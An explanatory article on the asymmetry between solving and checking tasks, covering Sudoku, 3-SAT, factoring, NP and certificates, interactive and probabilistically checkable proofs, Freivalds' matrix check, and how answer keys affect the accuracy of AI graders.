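# Asymmetry of verification: tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, and how answer keys, test suites and checkers change the balance

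## What it means for a task to be easier to check than to solve

Asymmetry of verification is the difference between the work of solving a task and the work of checking a proposed solution. Sudoku is the usual example. The solver starts with a nine-by-nine grid that has numbers printed in some of its cells, and must fill the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each number from 1 to 9 exactly once. Checking a finished grid takes much less work. The checker reads through 27 groups of nine cells (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) and looks at the original puzzle to confirm that the solver didn't change any printed numbers.

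Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, gathered solving times from puzzle websites. The mean was 8 minutes on a site used mostly by experienced solvers, and 23 minutes on one with a more general public and, apparently, harder puzzles. He traced the difficulty to how hard each deduction is and to how many cells are open to deduction at a given moment, since a solver who can make progress in only two places has to find them first. Neither affects someone checking a completed grid, who can read the 27 rows, columns and boxes in any order.

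The gap matters in artificial intelligence because developers train and test models on very large numbers of answers, and a person or program has to judge each one.

### Solvers, checkers and their costs

The *solver* is the person, program or model that produces candidates, and a *candidate* is any proposed solution, right or wrong. The *checker* is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects a candidate (much of the AI literature says "verifier"). *Solve cost* is the time, computation or money needed to find one correct solution. *Check cost* is the time, computation or money needed to judge one candidate. Dividing one by the other gives a measure of the asymmetry:

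$$R = \frac{\text{solve cost}}{\text{check cost}}$$

A task is easier to check than to solve if R is well above 1, and harder to check if R is below 1. If checking a finished Sudoku takes one minute, R is about 8 on the first of Pelánek's websites and about 23 on the second.

The effort of solving a task means the total effort needed to get one *correct* solution, including failed attempts. If a solver working by trial and error submits twenty grids before one passes, that total includes the effort of checking those twenty grids.

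*Preparation* is work that someone does once, before any candidate answers arrive, to make later checks easier or more accurate. Writing an exam's answer key is one example. R doesn't include preparation, so anyone who quotes R should also state how much preparation was done. Otherwise, a task can look easy to check only because someone has already done most of the checking.

R also depends on who does the work. Pelánek remarks that a fairly simple program can solve 1,000 Sudokus in under a second. A person takes a minute to check by hand a grid that the program solved in less than a thousandth of a second, so R for this pair is far below 1, although the puzzle is the same. R describes the task rather than the workers only if the solver and the checker have roughly similar abilities, as with two people or two copies of one AI model.

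### Wei's three groups of tasks

The idea is much older than its current name in AI, which comes from AI researcher Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A few months before that essay, Keles (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Verifiability is the Limit*, a post Wei recommends. Keles argued that AI models can take over writing code, but someone still has to establish that the code does what its owner intended, and how easily they can do so limits what programmers can hand over. Wei's own contribution was to sort tasks by whether solving or checking them is harder.

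Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, and Sudoku is one of Jason Wei's main examples. Others have what he calls near-symmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, more or less means adding them again. For still other tasks, a solution is harder to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for a general population would take years.

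Wei sorts tasks by example, without measurements or thresholds between groups. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a paper on AI systems that search the web for answers, set out the same groups within months of the essay. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides some experimental support for the sorting. In its experiments, AI models' accuracy at checking, relative to their accuracy at solving, was higher for Sudokus than for tasks where solving and checking require the same knowledge.

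A task can move to a different group, because people can improve its asymmetry by what Wei calls "front-loading some research about the task". Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written test cases that cover enough of what the code should do, a machine can run them on any submission in moments. The programming-practice site LeetCode works this way. Preparation helps only partly with a request like "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous Dutch players is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones. Wei also proposes "verifier's law", the much bolder claim about training that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

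### Two ways for a check to go wrong

So far, the effort of checking has meant the effort needed to reach a correct verdict, but real checkers make mistakes. They can pass a wrong candidate, which is a *false accept*, or turn down a right one, which is a *false reject*.

A checker that accepts every Sudoku grid requires no work and never rejects a correct grid. But it doesn't test whether a grid is correct, so it can't be used to measure how much work checking Sudoku takes. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any checker that requires little work because it skips the difficult part of the judgement.

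*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various checkers could judge 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, exactly half of them right, when given the known correct answers. The program math-verify, which compares answers by fixed rules and takes almost no computation, judged 85.6% of the numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of the text answers, where guessing at random would get 50%. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose AI model, judged 92.6% of the same text answers correctly. But Yan and colleagues observe that a model that generates text to reach a verdict typically uses about as much computation as the model that produced the answer, which brings R down towards 1. A much smaller model trained only to judge answers offers a middle ground, with 87.2% judged correctly.

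When most candidates are wrong, even a checker with a modest error rate can accept many wrong ones. Suppose a solver gets one candidate in ten right, and a checker passes every right candidate but also a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the checker passes all 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 91% of the time, yet nearly half of the 190 candidates it accepts are wrong. Someone who needs a right answer must then check all 190 again with a better checker, and that work counts as part of the effort of checking. The effort two checkers take is therefore comparable only if they make similar errors.

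False accepts and false rejects also need separate counts, since a single accuracy figure hides which error a checker makes more often. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports these counts for a checker that compared answers to open-ended questions with lists of accepted answers. In 624 answers, it made 5 false accepts and 66 false rejects, and most of the false rejects occurred because the list lacked a correct answer. A pass from this checker is good evidence but a rejection is weaker, so a user who wants to recover the wrongly rejected answers would have to check rejections against independent facts.

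### What the checker holds

The checker in that experiment had a list of accepted answers, which determined both how much work the check took and which errors it made. The same holds for competition mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students. The Mathematical Association of America's manual for 2008 (MAA) describes it as 15 questions in 3 hours, or 12 minutes a question, with every answer an integer from 000 to 999. A reader with the official answers can check a proposed answer by comparing three digits, which takes a second or two and puts R in the hundreds. A reader without them will have to work the problem for most questions, or at least find some way to test the number, and R falls to near 1.

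Both readers have the same problem and the same candidate, so R depends on what the checker has as well as on the task. A statement such as "competition problems are easy to check" is therefore incomplete without the qualifier "for a person with the answers".

VerifyBench also tests this directly. Yan and colleagues had twelve AI models judge the answers twice, once with the known correct answer and once without it. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% with the correct answer to 78.9% without it, on a set where guessing yields 50%. Ten other models also did worse without it, and the eleven losses ranged from 5.6 to 19 percentage points. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored below 50% both times. The correct answer did not help it, presumably because it could not compare that answer with the one it was judging.

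A checker that has the solution can be less capable than a solver, though. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model too weak to solve a problem from the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students in North America, can still compare a candidate answer with the given solution, because it does not have to search for one. The paper says this to defend its use of AI models as graders, so the claim is more an argument than a finding, but it fits the VerifyBench figures. Computer science has formal results in the same direction. *A Verifier Hierarchy* (2025), for instance, relates the speed of a check to the length of the certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to help the checker confirm it.

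A wrong answer key can make checking less accurate. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had AI models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks, and varied what the models received. With the official solution, the models' marks moved closer to those of human markers. With a deliberately false solution, the marks moved further away, although the models still tended to rank better answers above worse ones. The models deferred to the false solution to some extent, so they were partly checking whether answers agreed with a mistake. This took as much work as checking against a correct solution but produced less accurate marks.

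### What "checking Instagram" means

Wei's other well-known example is less clear-cut than Sudoku. Writing the code behind a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, he says, but any layperson can quickly verify whether the site works properly. R seems enormous here at first glance, perhaps larger than for any puzzle.

A layperson can check that a website works properly, in one sense, by opening it, posting a photograph and seeing that it appears. Keles describes checking a web page as almost literally "looking", and suspects that this is why AI models became popular for building the visible parts of software sooner than for the parts that run on a server. To check a server, someone has to prepare test inputs, send them, perhaps set up some temporary data, and compare the responses with the expected ones. Keles also says that performance, security and accessibility each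 need their own measurements, and complains that programmers tend to lump them together and neglect them.

Security is the hardest property of a website to check by looking. A secure site and an insecure one can look identical, because they differ in how they respond when someone does something ordinary users never try. A security check therefore has to cover inputs that nobody has sent yet. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* gives code security as its example of something harder to check than to write, since showing that code has no security holes can take a full audit or an exhaustive mathematical proof.

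Instagram had a flaw of this sort in the spring of 2026. According to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), a bug in the account recovery system may have let outsiders start a password reset and get into other people's accounts between April 17 and May 31. Hackread reported in *Instagram Recovery Tool Bug Exposed 20,225 Accounts to Password Reset Abuse* that Meta's filing with the Attorney General of Maine listed 20,225 people affected and May 31 as the date of discovery. A layperson who scrolled through some pictures in those six weeks and concluded that the app worked would have been right about the pictures, but as a judgment of the app's security, that conclusion would have been a false accept. Even Meta, with far better means of checking, did not find the bug until the end of May.

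"Checking Instagram" can mean several different checks, which take different amounts of work and are prone to different errors. Wei's example holds for the one that takes the least work. Sudoku doesn't have this problem because its rules define the whole task. Once the 27 groups and the printed numbers have been checked, nothing else about the grid can be wrong.

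## Problems whose answers can be confirmed by simple rules

Sudoku is what computer scientists call a constraint problem. A solution has to meet a list of conditions, each of which involves only a small part of it, such as nine cells of the Sudoku grid. A checker can test the conditions one at a time, in any order, without returning to any of them. A solver has to meet them all together, and may find many steps later that a choice made to satisfy one condition has made another impossible. This is why constraint problems often take much more work to solve than to check.

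### Three examples worked by hand

Checking a finished Sudoku requires no deduction or guessing, only reading the nine cells in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, or 243 cell readings in total. If the puzzle has 30 printed numbers, the solver faces 51 empty cells and about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them. The solver narrows these down by finding a cell whose row, column and box already contain eight different numbers between them and writing in the ninth, which often settles another cell. When such deductions run out, the solver guesses a number, follows the consequences, and goes back to change the guess if it leads to a contradiction, such as two 5s in the same row.

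The gap between solving and checking a Sudoku widens on bigger grids. A 16-by-16 grid has 48 groups of 16 cells, so checking it takes 768 readings, about three times as many as a 9-by-9 grid. With the same share of cells empty, the number of ways to fill them rises to about 10^194.

The second example, 3-SAT, has an even simpler form. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe it as a row of on/off switches with a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. A setting is a solution if it obeys every rule. Here are seven rules for three switches, A, B and C. At least one part of each rule must be true, so each rule forbids exactly one of the eight possible settings.

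| Rule | The one setting it forbids |
|---|---|
| 1. A on, or B on, or C on | all off |
| 2. A on, or B on, or C off | only C on |
| 3. A on, or B off, or C on | only B on |
| 4. A off, or B on, or C on | only A on |
| 5. A off, or B on, or C off | A and C on, B off |
| 6. A off, or B off, or C on | A and B on, C off |
| 7. A off, or B off, or C off | all on |

Suppose someone proposes A off, B on and C on. The checker finds that B satisfies rules 1 and 2, C satisfies rule 3, and A satisfies the other four, so the setting is a solution. Without this proposal, a solver may have to try all eight settings, because only this one works. With 100 switches there are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. Random puzzles change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.26 rules per switch. At that density, the checker for a 100-switch puzzle reads 426 rules and at most 1,278 switch positions.

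Factoring means finding the whole numbers that multiply to give a larger one. A checker can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. A solver who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) needs 23 divisions to find a factor. The difference is much larger for long numbers. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, in a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a thousandth of a second.

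### NP and the unproved gap

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a name for problems with quickly checkable answers. The definition uses *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes/no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains the yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker with two properties:

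- for every input whose answer is "yes", some certificate of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for every input whose answer is "no", the checker rejects every certificate.

A certificate for the question "Can this Sudoku be completed?" is a completed grid, and for 3-SAT it is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies the formula. Factoring can be turned into the yes/no question of whether a number has a factor between 2 and some limit, and the certificate is then such a factor. The theory has to cover Sudoku grids of every size, because there are only finitely many nine-by-nine puzzles and a very large table could hold all their answers.

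3-SAT and Sudoku on grids of any size are also *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any problem in NP into either one. A fast method for either would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete or published a polynomial-time algorithm for it on ordinary computers.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem. Whether the two classes differ is an open question, though most researchers believe they do (88% of the 124 who answered William Gasarch's 2018 poll). The gap between solving and checking the three problems above is therefore also a conjecture. People have searched for fast methods for decades without finding any, which is good evidence that none exists, but not proof.

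An observed gap between the difficulty of solving a problem and the difficulty of checking an answer can close when someone finds a faster algorithm. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, so every prime number had a certificate that could be checked quickly. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur, India, found a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no certificate.

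Proving that a gap can't close is difficult because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. A recent article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to show that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires something close to exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article's argument "falls far short of a proof" because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all SAT algorithms. Anthropic has since published a claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, a computer has checked the formal version but no human mathematician has, and the paper leaves P versus NP open.

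Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we would learn little about how hard a particular puzzle is. P and NP concern how solving time grows on the hardest inputs of each size, and most inputs that people care about may be much easier. For example, a solver who notices that 8,051 equals 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97, without any division. Programs for SAT make deductions much as Sudoku players do, and typically solve a random puzzle with 100 switches in a fraction of a second, although there are about 10^30 possible settings. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm can be useless in practice if the power of n, or the constant in front of it, is large enough.

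### A large gap needs a long answer

The length of the certificate puts a limit on the gap, and this limit does have a proof. *A Verifier Hierarchy* derives it by turning a checker into a solver. Suppose that every "yes" answer has a certificate of b bits and that one check takes time g. A solver can then go through all 2^b strings of b bits and check each of them. If one passes, the answer is "yes", and if none does, it is "no". This takes at most 2^b · g, so the time f that the fastest solver needs can't be greater:

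$$f \le 2^b \cdot g \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad b \ge \log_2\frac{f}{g}$$

The fraction f/g is R, the ratio of the work of solving to the work of checking, measured with the fastest solver instead of an ordinary one. Each extra bit in the certificate can at most double this ratio. If the checker receives only the answer, a true-or-false question has b = 1, so R is at most 2, and a multiple-choice question with four options has b = 2, so R is at most 4.

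AIME questions are a less extreme case, since a three-digit answer has about 10 bits. Checking all 1,000 possible answers against the official one, at one or two seconds each, would take 17 to 33 minutes, compared with the 12 minutes allowed per question. Students who could test as many answers as they liked would therefore need to do little mathematics.

A long answer allows a large gap between the difficulty of solving a problem and checking its answer, but doesn't guarantee one. The sum of two 900-digit numbers has about 3,000 bits, so the limit on R is about 2^3000, but R is close to 1.

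The limit also applies to the fastest solver, which may be much faster than the obvious one. *A Verifier Hierarchy* illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with strings like "abcabcabc" that repeat a shorter string. The certificate is the length of the repeated part, which takes only about log₂ n bits for a string of n characters. Checking one length takes about n steps and trying every length takes about n², so the gap is a factor of n, the most that log₂ n bits allow. The paper assumes this naive solver in its example and notes that faster ones may exist. String-matching algorithms from the 1970s find the repeated part in roughly n steps, so the gap nearly disappears when they are used.

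For 3-SAT with n switches, the certificate has n bits, so R can't exceed 2^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that solving really does take exponential time, at least 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than 0, as if a solver always had to try every combination of some fixed fraction of the switches. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the result and give the new solving time as

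$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent still grows without limit, but it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. This wouldn't put 3-SAT in P, because that would require an exponent no larger than a constant multiple of log n.

The result was still under review in November. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, were helping organise an independent assessment. A month after the announcements, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reported that no human had confirmed either proof. OpenAI also has a machine-checked proof. It covers a slightly weaker bound that would still refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

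Even if both proofs hold, nobody will solve a puzzle faster because of them. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch. The proof guarantees a faster solution than trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that both companies say in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run. The practical gap between solving and checking is therefore unchanged, and only the conjecture about its growth has to change. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out solving times of 2^(L^c) for any c below 1, where L is the length of the input. The new algorithms are consistent with it.

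### "No solution" and "no better solution"

The certificates so far have all been for "yes" answers. Adding an eighth rule to the table, "A on, or B off, or C off", forbids the only remaining setting, so the puzzle has no solution. No single setting of the switches can demonstrate this, so a proof has to combine the rules. Rules 1 and 2 differ only in C, so A or B must be on whatever C is. Rules 3 and 8 similarly require A to be on or B to be off. Together, these two conclusions force A on. But rules 4 to 7 force A off by the same reasoning, so the rules contradict each other.

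That took seven short steps for three switches. For larger puzzles, nobody knows a kind of proof that always stays short. The class *co-NP* contains the yes/no questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. Most researchers doubt that 3-SAT belongs to it, though this too is unproved. Factoring belongs to both NP and co-NP. For example, a checker can confirm that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80 by verifying that it equals 83 × 97 and that both of those numbers are prime.

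The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how much the two kinds of certificate can differ in size. The problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is a 3-SAT puzzle with one switch per number and two rules per triple, one forbidding all three switches from being on and the other forbidding all three from being off. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled it in 2016, in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The numbers up to 7,824 have such a colouring, which takes 7,824 bits to write down, less than a kilobyte. The proof that the numbers up to 7,825 have none took about two days on 800 processor cores and fills almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the colouring. The three also published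 a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which a checker can rebuild the full proof.

An ordinary Sudoku has the same divide. Puzzle setters promise exactly one solution. A completed grid shows that a solution exists, but confirming that it is the only one requires ruling out every other way to fill the empty cells.

Claims that a solution is the best possible are also claims that something doesn't exist, namely a better solution. Take the problem of packing 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A packing consists of 33 numbers, two for the position and one for the rotation of each small hexagon. In almost no time, a computer can check that all 66 corners lie inside the large hexagon and that none of the 55 pairs overlap, and then read off the large hexagon's size.

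Checking that 11 small hexagons fit inside a large one doesn't show that they wouldn't fit inside a smaller one. The large hexagon needs at least 11 times the area of a small one, so its side must be at least √11, or about 3.32, times as long. But the small hexagons leave gaps, and in the packing that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found in 2025, the side is about 3.93 times as long. The previous record packing was slightly larger, so it wasn't the best possible, even though it had passed every check for fit and size. Proving that a packing is the best means ruling out all of the infinitely many possible arrangements in smaller hexagons.

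For some optimisation problems, it is easy to check that a solution is optimal. Engineers can prove that a pipe network carries at most 50 litres a second by identifying a bottleneck, a set of pipes that all the water must pass through, whose capacities add up to 50. Every such network has a bottleneck whose total capacity equals the maximum flow. A checker can therefore confirm that a flow is optimal by verifying that it is feasible and that it equals the capacity of a bottleneck.

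### Checking a long proof without reading all of it

In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, whom it doesn't trust, and picks some of the questions at random. To show that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, the two first turn it into arithmetic. For each setting of the switches, every rule gets a score of 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and the scores are multiplied. The sum of these products over all settings is the number of solutions, so the prover has to convince the checker that the total is 0. Writing the scores as polynomials gives them values even when a switch is set to a number other than 0 or 1, such as 17. In the first round, the prover leaves the first switch as an unknown, adds up over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to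 the claimed total, picks a random number for the first switch, and asks the prover to justify the value there by doing the same with the second switch. After one round per switch, the checker calculates the final value directly from the rules. A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the false polynomial almost certainly has a wrong value at the random number, and the prover has to justify that value in the next round. If this happens in every round, the last value won't match the checker's own calculation. For 100 switches and 426 rules, if both sides use remainders modulo a prime above 2^100, the chance of a false accept is at most about 1 in 10^27. Freivalds' algorithm, a quick test for matrix products, uses randomness in a similar way.

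The *PCP theorem* ("probabilistically checkable proof") lets a checker test a written proof by reading a few randomly chosen bits. In an ordinary proof, a setting of the switches might break only one rule in a million, and a checker who looked at 1,000 rules would almost certainly miss it. The theorem avoids this problem by changing the formula. In Irit Dinur's version, as Brunner and colleagues state it, a polynomial-time procedure turns any 3-SAT formula into a somewhat longer one. If the old formula has a solution, so does the new one; if it doesn't, every setting of the new formula's switches breaks at least a fixed fraction ρ of its rules, however long the formula is. The prover writes down a setting for the new formula, and the checker picks rules at random and reads the three switches in each. If ρ were 1%, a false proof would pass 1,000 such tests with probability at most 0.99^1000,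 or about 1 in 23,000, and the checker would have read at most 3,000 bits.

This works for mathematical proofs too, because the question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most N steps?" is in NP. Stronger versions of the theorem also let the checker work out each random rule without writing down the whole new formula. In principle, then, a checker could test a suitably rewritten version of the 200-terabyte proof by reading a tiny part of it. This technique and the interactive proof make checking easier, but they don't make the proof easier to find. Someone would still have to find the original proof and then write out the longer new version. In the interactive proof, the only general methods known for the prover take a number of steps that grows nearly as fast as the number of settings.

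## Tasks that take about as much work to check as to solve

People who solve Sudokus or factor large numbers spend most of their effort searching, and a checker can skip the search. Many other tasks involve no search. Someone who adds two long numbers follows a known procedure, and a checker may have to follow much the same one, in which case R is close to 1.

### Adding two 900-digit numbers

Wei's example of near-symmetry is adding two 900-digit numbers. The solver goes through 900 columns from right to left, adding two digits and sometimes a carry in each, and writes down the result. A checker who has only the proposed sum can do the same additions and compare digits instead of writing them.

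No method can make checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers much less work than computing it, because the checker has to read all three numbers, about 2,700 digits. If it skipped one digit of the sum, it would accept a candidate that was wrong only in that digit. The solver reads 1,800 digits and writes about 900, which is hardly more work.

Schoolchildren used to check addition by "casting out nines", which takes about as much work as the addition itself. They added up the digits of each number, and repeated this until one digit was left. For 58 + 67 = 125, both 58 and 67 reduce to 4, and 125 reduces to 8, which matches 4 + 4. They didn't have to carry, but they still had to read and add every digit. The check also accepts any answer that is off by a multiple of 9, such as 152, which has the last two digits swapped.

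Comparing remainders after division by a random prime catches far more errors than comparing remainders after division by 9. *Lecture 13* (Rao, 2023) describes such a test for two people who each hold a long number and want to know whether the numbers are equal. One person picks a random prime and sends it to the other, along with the remainder of their own number. For 900-digit numbers and primes below 2.4 million, they exchange at most 44 bits instead of about 3,000, and miss a difference at most about 2% of the time. But each person still has to read their whole number to find its remainder, so the test reduces communication but not computation.

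If the solver writes down the carries, each column can be checked independently, so 900 people could check one column each at the same time. They would finish much sooner than one person, but their total work would be the same.

### Following someone else's script

Wei also mentions some data-processing programs, because following another person's code can take as long as writing your own. For example, a script might read a year of a shop's orders, remove duplicates, convert foreign currencies and print the total sales for each month. A Sudoku grid can be checked against the puzzle's rules, but the only test of a March total of £41,312 is the definition of the total itself, so confirming it means calculating it again from the orders.

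A checker who reads the script instead has to settle the same questions the programmer did, such as whether refunds appear as negative orders or in a separate file, whether two identical orders a minute apart are a duplicate or the customer wanted two, and which day's exchange rate applies. Answering these questions is most of the work of writing such a script, and having the finished code doesn't remove much of that work.

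Writing a second script and comparing the totals takes as much work as solving the task, and still produces a false accept if both programmers misunderstood the refunds in the same way. A partial check, such as confirming that the twelve monthly totals add up to the total for the year, takes less work. But a script that ignores refunds would pass this check, since both figures would be too high by the same amount.

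### Recalling a fact

If someone answers "Sydney" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a checker who knows that the capital is Canberra can reject the answer immediately, but a checker who doesn't know can't find the error by examining the word "Sydney". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* attributes AI models' weaker results at checking factual answers to this need for prior knowledge.

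This question stays near-symmetric with a reference book, since solver and checker would both look up Australia. Some other factual questions become much easier to check than to answer. A printed telephone directory is ordered by name, so finding out whose number is 555 0142 means reading through the numbers until it turns up, but checking whether it belongs to Anna Berg takes a single look-up. Factual questions are therefore near-symmetric only when the solver and the checker would need to know, or look up, the same thing.

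### Matrix products have a shortcut

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies the numbers in row i of A by the numbers in column j of B, pair by pair, and adds up the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, so this schoolbook method takes n³ in total.

The product of two large matrices can be checked with less work than multiplying them again, using a method the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the late 1970s. Two papers from 2025 nonetheless treat checking a product as redoing the work. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* calls it "essentially as costly as performing the multiplication itself". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* contrasts matrix products with Sudoku and 3-SAT, and concludes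 that checking a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". This is true if it means only that the gap isn't exponential, since multiplying matrices doesn't take exponential time.

Given A, B and a proposed product C, one round of Freivalds' algorithm works like this:

1. Choose a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
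3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if A(Br) and Cr are the same, and reject it otherwise.

The checker saves work through the order of multiplication. A(Br) always equals (AB)r, but calculating A(Br) avoids working out AB and takes only two products of a matrix and a single column, at n² multiplications each.

Here is an example with one wrong entry:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

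There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The wrong entry is in the second column of C, so the check detects it only when the second number in r is 1. Errors can also cancel out. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives an example in which one entry is too low by 1 and its neighbour in the same row is too high by 1. With r = (1, 1), the two errors sum to zero and go undetected, but r = (1, 0) includes only the first error, so the check detects it.

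In both examples, half of the choices miss the error. It can never be more than half, whatever the size of the matrices and however many entries are wrong. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d, in some row i and column j, that isn't 0. The round accepts C only if every entry of Dr is 0, including this one:

$$(Dr)_i = d\,r_j + (\text{terms that depend on the other numbers in } r)$$

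Suppose the checker has chosen all the numbers in r except r_j. Setting r_j to 0 or 1 gives two values of (Dr)_i that differ by d, so at most one of them is 0. Since r_j is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the round misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

If C is the correct product, A(Br) always equals Cr, so a single mismatch proves that C is wrong. If the checker picks a new random r for each round, the chance that a wrong C passes all k rounds is at most 1/2^k (UIUC, *Freivalds Trick and Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, 2019).

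### How much work the shortcut saves

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 10^9 multiplications. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) counts one round of the check as three products of a matrix and a column, or 3 × 10^6 multiplications, so R, the ratio of solving work to checking work, is about 333. Twenty rounds take 6 × 10^7 multiplications and miss an error with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. R is then still about 17.

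The checker can reach the same certainty in one round by choosing the numbers in r from a larger range. If each is a random whole number from 0 to 1,000,000, at most one of the 1,000,001 values of r_j can make (Dr)_i equal to 0, by the same argument as before. The chance of a false accept is then below one in a million after 3 × 10^6 multiplications, though of longer numbers. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking AI computations run on someone else's computer, uses the equivalent rule for remainders modulo a prime.

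The schoolbook method isn't the fastest way to multiply matrices, so comparing the check with it overstates the check's advantage. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs fewer multiplications. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 282 million multiplications by Strassen's method and 1,074 million by the schoolbook one. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check take about 63 million, so R falls from 17 to about 4.5.

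Checking the product of two small matrices can take more work than calculating it. One round on the 2×2 example takes 12 multiplications, while calculating AB takes only 8. Twenty rounds take 60n² multiplications, which is less than n³ only when n is above 60. So the two papers from 2025 are more or less right about small matrices.

Computer hardware also narrows the gap. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports timings of ten rounds of the check on three kinds of chip. As the matrices grew, the ratio of checking time to multiplication time fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. But modern chips multiply large square matrices much more efficiently than they multiply a matrix by a few columns, so the matrices have to be larger before checking saves time. Computers also usually round their results, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the product is correct. The checker then has to allow small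 differences and may miss small errors.

A language model gets this saving only if it carries out Freivalds' steps or runs a program that does. The models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* judged each product by reasoning in writing. A model that judges a product by multiplying the matrices itself repeats the solver's work. Even a model that follows Freivalds' steps in writing can make an arithmetic mistake and reject a correct product.

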